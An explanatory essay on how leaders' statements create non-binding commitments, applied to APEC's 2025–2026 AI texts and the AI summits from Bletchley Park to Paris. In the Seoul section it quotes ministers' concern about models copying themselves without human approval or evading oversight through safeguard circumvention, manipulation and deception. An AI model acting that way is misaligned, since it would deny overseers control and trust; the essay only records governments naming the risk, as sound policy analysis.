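# Non-binding commitments and dialogue on AI safety in regional and multilateral leaders' forums

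## What a leaders' statement is and in what sense it commits anyone

A leaders' statement is a text that heads of state or government agree on, or that their host issues, when they meet. It may be called a declaration, communiqué, outlook or something else. Most summits produce at least one, and since 2023 many of these statements have included a passage on artificial intelligence (AI). In this passage, which is usually short, governments name some risks and promise some action and further talks.

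Hardly any of these promises create a legal duty. Lawyers call the rest soft commitments, which are promises that should guide governments' conduct but that no court will enforce. A treaty, by contrast, is a written agreement by which states mean to bind themselves under international law. Only one treaty deals with AI as such, a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024. The effect of the other texts depends largely on what governments do after the meeting. Many texts contain a dialogue clause, in which governments promise to start or continue talks. Some also set up a follow-up mechanism, which is anything that carries the promise forward, such as a report, a body, a deadline or another meeting.

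AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes every few months. Summit texts often use looser phrases such as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which also cover privacy, bias and consumer protection. A sentence containing the word "safe" may therefore have little to do with AI safety as defined here.

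### How governments write a summit text

Each leader appoints a senior official, called a sherpa, to negotiate the statement on their behalf. Practice differs between forums, but the host's sherpa usually circulates a first draft weeks or months before the summit. Other governments propose changes, and disputed wording goes into square brackets. Ministries with the relevant expertise often settle the specialised paragraphs, so language on AI may come from an earlier meeting of digital ministers and reach the leaders almost finished. The sherpas then work through the remaining brackets. Any wording still in dispute on the last night, typically on a war or trade, goes to the leaders.

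Most forums adopt texts by consensus, which requires only that no member objects. One member can block a sentence or, more often, dilute it by replacing a date with "in due course", changing "will" to "will endeavour to", or adding the word "voluntary". Sometimes members write the disagreement into the text. At Hamburg in 2017, the G20 communiqué took note of the US decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the other leaders affirmed their own support for it. At Bali in 2022, the G20 text recorded that most members condemned the war in Ukraine and that there were other views.

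If that fails too, the host can issue a chair's summary, for which the host alone is responsible. Papua New Guinea had to do this as host of APEC in 2018, when the United States and China could not agree on wording about trade. A chair's summary is poor evidence of what any other government promised, and a readout, which is one government's own account of a meeting, is even weaker evidence. The United Nations General Assembly is a partial exception because it can vote, but sponsors of a resolution usually seek consensus there as well, since a vote shows publicly who disagrees.

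The host has more influence than any other member. It picks the themes, writes the first draft of the statement and decides which ministers meet beforehand. In forums where the host changes every year, a subject that one host cared about can disappear under the next unless permanent staff keep it going, and several of the forums that have taken up AI have no permanent staff.

| Forum | Members | Main purpose | Permanent secretariat |
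|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | 21 economies around the Pacific, among them the United States, China, Japan and Russia | Trade and economic cooperation | Yes, in Singapore |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the European Union also takes part | Coordination among rich democracies | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Coordination among large economies | No |
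| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian states | Regional economic, political and security cooperation | Yes, in Jakarta |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members such as Indonesia and Iran | Coordination among emerging economies | No |
| United Nations | 193 states | Peace, development and human rights | Yes, in New York |
| AI summits | No fixed membership; each host invites governments and companies | AI alone | No |

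### The line between a treaty and a soft commitment

States wrote down the general rules on treaties in 1969. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as an "international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. Under Article 26, which Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) reproduces, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A government that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong and owes a remedy, while one that breaks a soft commitment may face only anger or embarrassment.

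The convention does not explain how to tell whether an agreement is "governed by international law", as the definition requires. Courts have settled on whether the states intended to be legally bound. Mathias Forteau, a French international lawyer, collected the case law in a 2025 report for the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law. Several of the cases concern texts much like a summit communiqué.

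Heads of state and government can commit their countries without any special document of authority, but a declaration they sign is not always a treaty. The International Court of Justice held that the Maroua Declaration, which the leaders of Cameroon and Nigeria signed to trace a boundary between their countries, was a treaty. The Charaña Declaration, which the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed, was not, because the court found no intention to be bound. Leaders at a summit can therefore bind their states, but they normally choose not to.

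A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In the Aegean Sea case of 1978, Greece relied on a communiqué from a meeting of the Greek and Turkish prime ministers. The International Court of Justice did not dismiss it for being a communiqué, but concluded from its terms and circumstances that the two men had made no unconditional commitment. In a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the court held that minutes signed by their foreign ministers created rights and obligations, because the minutes listed commitments and did more than record a discussion. The court did not think it necessary to consider what the ministers might have intended. It set out its current test in 2018, when it rejected Bolivia's claim that Chile had a duty to negotiate access to the Pacific. If a text lacks express terms showing a legal commitment, the court examines all the evidence objectively,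 including the wording, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations.

The closest parallel to an AI statement with a dialogue clause is the declaration on conduct in the South China Sea that China and the ASEAN states signed in 2002. It looked fairly formal, with a preamble, signatures and the word "Parties", and it twice used "undertake", a verb common in treaties. An arbitral tribunal nevertheless found that it was not a binding agreement. According to the International Law Commission report, the tribunal examined each verb. Much of the text reaffirmed duties the states already had, and "agree" appeared only in a promise to work towards a future code. Other passages were permissive, such as the one in which the parties "stand ready to continue their consultations and dialogues". The drafting history and the parties' later conduct supported the same conclusion. The tribunal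 also rejected China's argument that a series of bilateral statements had reinforced one another until they became binding. On that reasoning, leaders would not take on a legal duty merely by repeating a statement on AI risk at successive summits.

Government lawyers know these cases and choose words accordingly. Portugal told the General Assembly's legal committee that non-binding texts typically have "signatories" where treaties have "parties", and "will" and "decide" where treaties have "shall" and "agree". Malaysia follows much the same convention but warned that other countries may read the words differently. Certain clauses also suggest that a text is a treaty. The International Court of Justice found that a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty partly because it had a provision on entry into force. Provisions on ratification, registration with the United Nations or the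 settlement of disputes are similar evidence, and a summit communiqué normally has none of them.

Verbs weaker than "will" commit a government to much less. A government uses "will" to announce its own future action, "encourage" to hand a task to others, often companies, and "recognise" to state a belief without asking anyone to act. All three are non-binding under the legal test, so finding that a text is non-binding leaves open most of what matters about it.

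### The International Law Commission's current project

Governments now make so many non-binding agreements that the International Law Commission took up the topic in 2023. Forteau is its special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that a funding crisis at the United Nations shortened the 2025 session and pushed the debate on the distinction into 2026. The Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026) and approved the matching chapter of its annual report on 27 July. It issued the final report on 14 September, and the report is on the agenda of the General Assembly's legal committee.

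The drafts mostly confirm the case law. Whether an agreement binds depends on what the participants intended. If they don't state their intention expressly, readers establish it case by case from a set of indicators weighed together. The drafts use "participants" because "parties" is a term from treaty law. Their definition of a non-binding agreement covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A chair's summary would presumably fall outside this definition because it isn't an agreement.

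The longest argument was about the effect of a clause in which governments state that a text is not binding. Forteau first proposed that such a clause should be "sufficient" to identify their intention, but the adopted wording is "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, speaking as chair of the drafting committee, explained that other provisions, such as a procedure for settling disputes, might contradict the clause. Some members wanted a formal presumption that a text with such a clause is not binding, and others opposed any presumption. There was also concern that governments could use the clause to write obligations and then deny them. Summit communiqués seldom include such a clause, but Santalova notes that its absence does not by itself make a text binding.

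The list of indicators and the legal side effects of non-binding texts remain for 2027. The words "as such" leave room for these side effects. A non-binding text can help to interpret a treaty, contribute to customary law or serve as a step towards a later treaty. Members were more cautious about estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position that others have relied on.

Governments can also combine binding and non-binding provisions in one agreement. The Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, which deals with crime at sea, is expressly non-binding except for one provision, on consultations. Forteau had argued that a single binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty, and has promised to deal with such exceptions in the commentary. The example suggests that governments could make consultation on AI binding and leave their other commitments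 non-binding.

### Why governments choose promises that do not bind them

Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), gave four reasons why governments choose informal agreements. They are quick to make. They avoid ratification, which for a treaty in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They are easy to revise when circumstances change. They are also less visible as pledges, so governments can back out more easily. All four reasons apply fairly well to AI, which can change a good deal between annual summits.

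Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treated softness as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a text binds. Precision is how exactly it describes the conduct it calls for. Delegation is how far states let a third party interpret and supervise it. A text can be weak on obligation and strong on the other two. Abbott and Snidal argued that states accept softer arrangements because hard ones are harder to negotiate and limit sovereignty more, and because governments that are unsure how a problem will develop do not want to commit to fixed terms.

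Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer added a less obvious reason to choose a non-binding text in *International Soft Law* (2010). Punishing a state for breaking a treaty often harms both sides, because trade stops, cooperation ends, and nobody receives what the violator loses. States that expect some breaches may rationally prefer a form with milder penalties, even though it deters less. They also pointed to problems of pure coordination, where everyone wants to do the same thing and only needs to know what it is, so a non-binding text works about as well as a treaty.

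Such texts may change conduct in several ways. A government that breaks its word may be trusted less the next time it makes a promise. Officials and companies can learn from a common text what others expect, which matters when they are already writing standards. Domestic groups can hold a leader to a published sentence, as dissidents in the Soviet bloc did with the human rights passages of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which its signatories had deliberately not made a treaty. A summit can also create a body that outlasts it. The G7 summit of 1989 set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose non-binding recommendations against money laundering have shaped legislation around the world. Legislators also borrow wording from non-binding texts. The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 closely follows one in a non-binding recommendation of the OECD, an organisation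 of mostly rich countries.

Sceptics answer that these are the successes, and that most summit language is what game theorists call cheap talk, statements that anyone can make without sacrifice and that leave everyone's incentives unchanged. Leaders will sign the same paragraph whether or not they intend to act. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with treaties at high rates because they promise only what they would have done anyway. If that is true of treaties, it should be at least as true of communiqués, and a high compliance score (a researcher's rating of how far governments did what a text promised) does not show that the text had any effect.

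Which side is right depends largely on the kind of problem. Suppose two governments need a common format for reporting AI incidents, and each benefits only if both use the same one. Once a statement names a format, neither has a reason to depart from it.

Now suppose each government must decide whether to impose strict safety tests on its own developers. Using invented numbers, each gains 3 if both impose the tests and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it falls behind and gets 0 while the other gets 4. Each government is better off by 1 if it skips the tests, whatever the other does. A joint statement doesn't change these numbers, but a penalty for breaking a promise could. Let R be the loss of standing for a government that others catch breaking its word, and p the probability that they catch it. A government is then better off keeping its promise if p × R is greater than 1. If nobody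 checks, p is close to zero and no plausible R is large enough. AI safety includes both kinds of problem, and a statement that helps with the first may have no effect on the second.

### Five questions to put to any text

The legal test classifies texts only as binding or non-binding, so it can't distinguish one soft commitment from another. Five questions capture most of the differences: who is to act, what they are to do, by when, who checks, and what happens next. The first three concern precision in Abbott and Snidal's sense. The fourth affects p, the chance that anyone notices a breach, and the fifth concerns whether a breach has consequences.

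Here is a weak sentence, invented for the purpose: "We recognise the importance of safe AI and encourage all stakeholders to continue their dialogue."

The leaders themselves only "recognise", and they leave any action to "stakeholders", a word that covers every company, university and ministry without singling any out. The statement sets no subject or date for the stakeholders' talks, and nobody checks whether they happen. "Continue" hints at some follow-up, but the statement names no meeting or host. The promise is impossible to break, which is probably why all the governments could accept it.

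A strong sentence, also invented, might read: "By 30 June 2027 each member will publish the results of its safety tests on frontier AI models; the secretariat will report to ministers on what each has published, and leaders will discuss that report at their next summit."

"Each member" is better than "members" because a collective promise lets each government wait for the others to act. The act and the date are specific enough that an outsider could tell on 1 July which governments had kept the promise. The secretariat checks whether they have, though the G7 and the G20 would first have to find someone to do this. The report then goes back to the leaders, so a government that published nothing would at least have to be present when they discussed it.

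Under this sentence, a member that runs no tests still has no results to publish, and would comply by doing nothing. The sentence also sets no threshold for "frontier AI models", so each government could decide which models count. The European Union's AI Act deals with a similar problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A summit text could use such a figure, but the figure would need regular revision.

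Even without the gaps, the strong sentence would not be legally binding. It uses "will" where a treaty would use "shall", and it has no provision on ratification or entry into force. If a negotiator added these, the draft would go to legal advisers in every capital, and the date and the secretariat's report would likely be among the first things some advisers asked to remove.

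## APEC: from the Gyeongju AI initiative to the Shenzhen Outlook

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) began in 1989 as a meeting of ministers from twelve countries, and its leaders have met nearly every year since 1993. It now has 21 members, which it calls economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part in their own right, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. Its leaders adopt statements by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia have all at least tolerated the full text of each one.

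APEC does not negotiate treaties. In *APEC不签条约*, the Chinese commentator 听风译码 (2026) cites China's foreign ministry as saying that APEC documents have no legal force, but that members have a political and moral responsibility to do what they can to carry them out. Between November 2025 and November 2026, members adopted several texts that deal with or touch on AI, first under South Korea as host and then under China.

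### The Gyeongju initiative

At Gyeongju on 1 November 2025, the leaders adopted the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a four-page programme for 2026 to 2030. It aims to raise growth through AI, help all members take part in the technology through cooperation and training, and attract investment in the data centres and power supply that AI needs.

Seven of the twelve actions that follow use the verb "encourage", and most of the other verbs are about as strong, such as "promote", "explore", "support" and "facilitate". For example, members are to encourage voluntary reviews of how ready their economies are for AI, and to share information about retraining programmes. The word "will" appears once, in a description of an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information-sharing. Korea alone is to fund and run the centre, and the other leaders only "acknowledge" that decision.

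The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the initiative. The closest action is on "secure and reliable adoption", in which leaders promise to continue efforts to enhance security, trustworthiness and reliability. On a generous reading, reliability could cover some malfunctions, but the leaders list policies on the workforce, education and training as the means and do not mention testing models.

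One of the initiative's actions covers exchange between members, but only the voluntary sharing of policies and best practices "aimed at AI development and adoption". The main Gyeongju declaration (APEC, 2025) likewise presents knowledge sharing and voluntary exchanges of scientists as ways to strengthen innovation. A government could use the initiative to tell other members about a dangerous safety test result, but it contains no request to do so. The word "dialogue" also appears once, in reference to investment in infrastructure.

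The follow-up mechanism is more definite than the actions. Two standing groups of officials, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, are to review progress together every year, with a final review in 2030. The steering group also reports to senior officials. However, the reviewers come from the governments under review, and the leaders set no targets for them to measure progress against. The leaders also acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", wording that a government can cite if its own approach is criticised.

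### Chengdu, July 2026

China hosted APEC in 2026, and the members' digital ministers met in Chengdu in July. In the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), adopted on 23 July, they went further than the leaders had at Gyeongju by naming some risks: data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". They were plainly most worried about scams, expressing "deep concern" and describing the damage to savings and public trust, but they did not elaborate on AI misuse.

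The ministers called on members to promote innovation that addresses the risks, including through cooperation and the exchange of information. "Call on" is a little stronger than "encourage", but they were mainly calling for innovation, which every government present already wanted. Of the three kinds of harm that AI safety covers, they mentioned only misuse, and not malfunction or loss of human control.

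A High-Level Forum on AI met in the same city the next day. Its statement (APEC, 2026) contains the year's clearest clause on dialogue. Members are "committed to organizing policy dialogues on AI" during the plenary meetings of the Digital Economy Steering Group. APEC's other texts on AI mostly use "committed" for general aims, but this clause specifies topics and a regular meeting at which to discuss them. The topics are innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". Safety is not listed, but an official who wanted to discuss it could argue that it is one of the "other emerging issues".

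Both Chengdu texts also include a request for members to support open-source models that use "strong security assurance through development and deployment". This is probably the most specific sentence on safe practice in the year's texts, because it concerns how developers build and release a model. It doesn't define the assurance or specify who should judge it.

According to the APEC secretariat's account, *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), participants thought the challenge had shifted from developing more powerful models to turning the technology into practical benefits. They also wanted more transparency from AI developers, chiefly because people would not adopt AI they did not trust. The forum's statement did not include the request for transparency.

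### An "important consensus"

Chen Xu, a former Chinese ambassador to the United Nations, chaired APEC's senior officials in 2026. On 17 November, the day before the summit, Chen told reporters in Shenzhen that members had reached an important consensus around AI-related issues, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Chen said their discussions covered "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" and, for the first time, the role of data in AI's growth.

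Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, noted that Chen gave no details of what the members had agreed. The announcement is roughly equivalent to a readout, since one government's official was describing the views of 21 governments. It can be compared with the text the leaders adopted two days later.

### What the leaders adopted at Shenzhen

The Shenzhen Outlook, which APEC (2026) adopted on 19 November, is mostly about trade, transport links, energy and small businesses. Near the beginning, the leaders reaffirm APEC's "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles". Although this phrase describes the forum rather than the document, it leaves little doubt that the leaders meant the Outlook to be non-binding, and the legal test depends on their intent.

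Only one sentence, in paragraph 12, deals with risk. Leaders encourage economies to address "potential risks", such as internet scams, data breaches and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies". The list is almost the same as the ministers' list from Chengdu, but the leaders write "potential risks" instead of "risks" and "encourage" instead of "call on". They do ask economies to address the risks directly, whereas the ministers asked for innovation that would do so. The ministers also mentioned AI and the exchange of information about the risks, and the leaders' sentence includes neither.

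In the Chinese text released by the state news agency Xinhua, however, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望 建设亚太共同体，促进共同繁荣* (2026), the same sentence refers to the deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", as the ministers' statement had. Someone who read only the Chinese would conclude that 21 leaders had named AI misuse as a risk, which they did not do in the text in English, APEC's working language.

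The change of vocabulary is clear in paragraph 13, which uses "digital and emerging technologies" seven times and "AI" only once, in the title of the Gyeongju initiative, which the leaders commend. They also support "responsible approaches" to such technologies without describing one. These paragraphs don't mention safe deployment, which the consensus that Chen announced may have covered.

One of the Outlook's companion documents, a statement on employment and prosperity, is about how technology will affect jobs. In it, APEC (2026) promises to retrain workers, spread new technologies across the economy and protect workers' rights. The word "safety" appears once, in the phrase "occupational safety and health".

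The leaders do not promise dialogue on AI safety in either the Outlook or the employment statement. They commend APEC's past efforts "to advance discussions" on digital and emerging technologies and want "this important work" to continue, but they do not mention safety in that connection, and they do not repeat the Chengdu commitment to hold policy dialogues on AI. Elsewhere in the Outlook, they do agree to strengthen communication and cooperation on global economic imbalances, even though the United States and China have quarrelled over that subject for years.

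### The five questions

The answers below cover the Gyeongju initiative as a whole, the Outlook's sentence on risks, and the employment statement.

| Question | Gyeongju AI initiative (2025) | Shenzhen Outlook, sentence on risks (2026) | Shenzhen employment statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to act? | Economies, APEC's working groups and companies; Korea alone for the AI centre | Economies | The leaders together, with the human resources working group in charge of the work |
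| What are they to do? | Share practices, train people, review their own readiness, attract investment | Address data breaches, scams and malicious misuse of technology | Retrain workers, spread new technologies, protect workers' rights |
| By when? | The programme ends in 2030; no action has a date | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Two working groups, once a year | Nobody | Senior officials, in an annual report |
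| What happens next? | Yearly progress reviews and a final review in 2030 | Nothing specific to the risks | Yearly reporting |

The leaders' only sentence about risk has the weakest follow-up of the three. A government that did nothing about misuse before the 2027 summit would not have to explain itself to anyone, and could fairly claim that the word "encourage" left the decision to it. Under the employment statement, a named group does the work and the results go into an annual report, so APEC can evidently attach follow-up to a text when its members care enough about the subject or consider it harmless enough.

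The Gyeongju initiative does better than the Outlook on the last two questions, but its advantage is limited. Regular reviews usually raise p, the chance that others notice a broken promise. Here they can't raise it by much, because the actions are voluntary, so an economy that skips its readiness review has broken no promise that a reviewer could report. The reviews may be more useful as a source of information, since officials from all the members have to meet every year and describe what they are doing about AI.

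### What Trump and Xi told the meeting

Donald Trump called AI "super intelligence", or SI, at the leaders' plenary on 19 November. He said it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The quotations are from the White House press pool, as reported in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which added that the pool's excerpts mentioned no new executive action or bill.

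Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which relied on CBS News, and Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead quoted Trump as rejecting "globalist regulation". "Robust" and "globalist" sound somewhat alike, and one set of listeners probably misheard. The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation would extend to strict laws at home, whereas opposition to globalist regulation leaves a government free to regulate its own companies. Trump was rejecting rules in either version, and talks about the "bad elements" would have been compatible with both.

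Xi Jinping, who chaired the meeting, spoke of AI mainly as a source of growth. IANS quoted him as calling the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asking members to improve cross-border data flows and use AI to upgrade their industries. He also appealed to the leaders to keep trade and technology open, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). China would give $20 million for APEC cooperation and set up institutions in fields that include digital technology. As with Korea's AI centre the year before, the host made and funded the most concrete offer, which placed no obligation on other members.

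In Shenzhen, Xi raised AI safety separately with Trump and urged their two countries to coordinate on it, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

### Why the text is thin

The obvious explanation for why the Shenzhen Outlook does not go further on AI is that the United States would not accept more, and some of the evidence fits. Any one member can keep a sentence out of an APEC text by objecting, and the American president expressed firm opposition to regulating AI to the other leaders. China seems to have wanted a weightier result. Days before the summit, its foreign ministry was seeking a "Shenzhen declaration" with tangible outcomes on AI and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). The summit produced an "Outlook" instead, but the title is weak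 evidence of a lesser result because APEC (2026) lists the document on its website as the "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration".

There is also a precedent in the 2025 Gyeongju declaration, which left out a phrase about a rules-based trading system with the World Trade Organization at its core. The phrase had been in every APEC declaration since 2021 (Manila Bulletin, 2025). Analysts thought the omission reflected Washington's views, according to The Tribune's *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as APEC Summit concludes* (2025).

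This evidence is circumstantial, because no published source identifies a government that asked for weaker language on AI at Shenzhen or describes a draft with a safety commitment that was later removed. Trump's speech shows the US position on the day of adoption, but officials had presumably settled nearly all of the wording by then.

Several facts count against this reading. In July, American officials had allowed a ministers' statement that mentioned AI misuse. "Digital and emerging technologies" also replaces "AI" in passages unrelated to risk. For example, the employment statement reuses the Gyeongju initiative's clause on workers' differing levels of "foundational AI knowledge", but changes the phrase to "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge". That wording is so awkward that it looks like the result of a decision to remove the word "AI" everywhere. If so, we can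 infer little about anyone's attitude to safety from its absence in the sentence on misuse. The Chinese translators may have worked from an earlier draft or from the ministers' text. One guess is that members avoided the word because they could not agree on what to call the technology, given that Trump now prefers "super intelligence".

APEC had also said little about AI safety before the Shenzhen negotiations, and its Gyeongju initiative a year earlier did not address risk. APEC exists to promote trade and growth, and the officials who handle AI there come largely from digital and telecommunications ministries. China may not have pushed for more on safety in this forum, either. Xi spoke about growth to the full meeting, raised safety with Trump in private, and has promoted a separate international organisation for AI governance. On this evidence, APEC's purpose and its consensus rule probably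 explain most of why it has said so little about safety. American resistance is a further limit, though the members may never have tested it.

### Whether a thin text is worth having

Singh (2026), in *Shenzhen APEC*, judged the summit a success for its host but not a breakthrough, and gave it credit because all 21 members took part and adopted a document. APEC had failed to do this in 2018. The United States and China both signed the 2026 document despite their many disputes that year. On 16 November, three days before the Outlook, Washington had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad.

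听风译码 attributes APEC's 37-year survival to its lack of legal force. The essay compares the forum to a group chat for the residents of an apartment building, where nobody can issue a fine, but if someone blocks the corridor, the whole building knows by the next day. The comparison works best for conduct that other members can easily see, such as a new tariff, but a government that quietly lets its developers skip a safety test may go unnoticed for years.

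APEC's membership is a better argument for the forum. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, takes part alongside the United States and China, though it has no seat at the United Nations and seldom sits in other forums with Beijing. The annual summit also brings leaders to the same city, so APEC could claim some credit for agreements they reach on the margins, whatever its own text contains. At Lima in 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in a side meeting that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

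By contrast, Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in Shenzhen. Zhu was describing the whole event, including the meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin that overshadowed it, but the judgement also fits the paragraphs on AI, which required no government to do anything it was not already doing. APEC's record with firmer promises is not encouraging. In 1994 its leaders set deadlines for free and open trade, 2010 for the richer members and 2020 for the others. In 2026 the Associated Press still described APEC as moving "ever so slowly" towards a free trade zone, while crediting it with keeping members talking through wars and trade disputes.

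The signatures of rivals on the Outlook also prove less than they seem to, because the deliberate misuse it lists alongside scams and data breaches is mostly the work of criminals, whom every government opposes. The United States and China can both oppose AI-enabled fraud without giving anything up. Their rivalry is over how fast and how carefully their own developers build frontier models, where each government gains by cutting corners whatever the other does. The Outlook does not address this, so it cannot show that the two countries have moved closer to agreement on it.

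The sceptics have the stronger argument about the Outlook itself, but the Chengdu statements are harder to dismiss. They record that ministers from the United States and China regard misuse of AI as a subject for exchanging information, and they commit members to policy dialogues in a group that meets regularly. An official who proposes a session on misuse, or on how to check the security of open-source models, can cite both texts if a colleague objects that the subject is outside APEC's remit. Viet Nam hosts APEC in 2027, and the agenda of the steering group's plenary that year will show whether anyone has proposed such a session.

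## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Unlike APEC, the AI summits deal only with AI. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since.

Each government decides for itself whether to endorse a summit declaration, so no single government can veto a sentence, as an APEC member could. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to endorse the text without stopping the others. It can also join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley declaration in October 2024. However, a host that wants many endorsements still has a reason to write a text that nearly everyone will accept.

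### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The United States and China both endorsed it, as did India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Russia was the most obvious absentee.

The governments were mainly concerned with frontier AI. They wrote that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the best-known sentence, they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of these models. The passage covers misuse, accidents and loss of control, and no APEC text has a comparable passage.

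In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments' promises were much more cautious than their warning. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each government to decide whether action is appropriate. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to write its own "risk-based policies". They only encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

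In the dialogue clause, the governments resolved to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Setting a year for the next meeting was a modest commitment, but outsiders could check it, and the governments did meet that year.

The participating governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Officials had presumably settled the wording before the discussion began. Two of the summit's more practical results came the next day in separate statements by the British chair. One announced a report on the state of the science, and the other recorded support from a smaller group, without China, for government testing of new models.

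### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, and governments issued texts at two levels. Only ten countries and the European Union joined the leaders' text of 21 May, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024); China, India and Brazil did not. The leaders backed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They referred to a "broad range of risks" but did not name any catastrophic risk.

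The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a more exact statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it were able or inclined to copy itself without human approval or to "evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception". This is the most detailed description of loss of control in any of the texts from the four summits. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia accepted the statement. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

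The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took measures against them. They would do this with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. Unlike most soft commitments, this one had a subject and a deadline, but ministers could have kept it without producing any proposals. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made it sound firmer by announcing that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". The Paris statement nine months later contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

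In their clause on dialogue, the leaders affirmed a "common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue on AI but said little about what they would discuss. They also looked forward to a third gathering in France, which they already called the "AI Action Summit", so the word "Safety" had been dropped from the title by May 2024.

### Paris, February 2025

The copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the list.

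The signatories set six priorities. The first was to make AI accessible and reduce digital divides. Safety appeared in the second, as one of seven adjectives in the phrase "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The other four concerned innovation, jobs, sustainability and the coordination of governance. The practical results reflected the same emphasis: a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a planned network of observatories on AI and work.

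In a short paragraph on safety, governments wrote that the economic and social benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their only promise about risk was to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

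The dialogue clause refers to "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on governance, with safety as one topic among many. Participants also reaffirmed the promise they had made at the United Nations to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel there. They named four events for following up on their commitments, none of which was another summit in this series.

The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reports that all EU member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. It classes the statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), so refusing to sign meant declining a text that created no legal duty.

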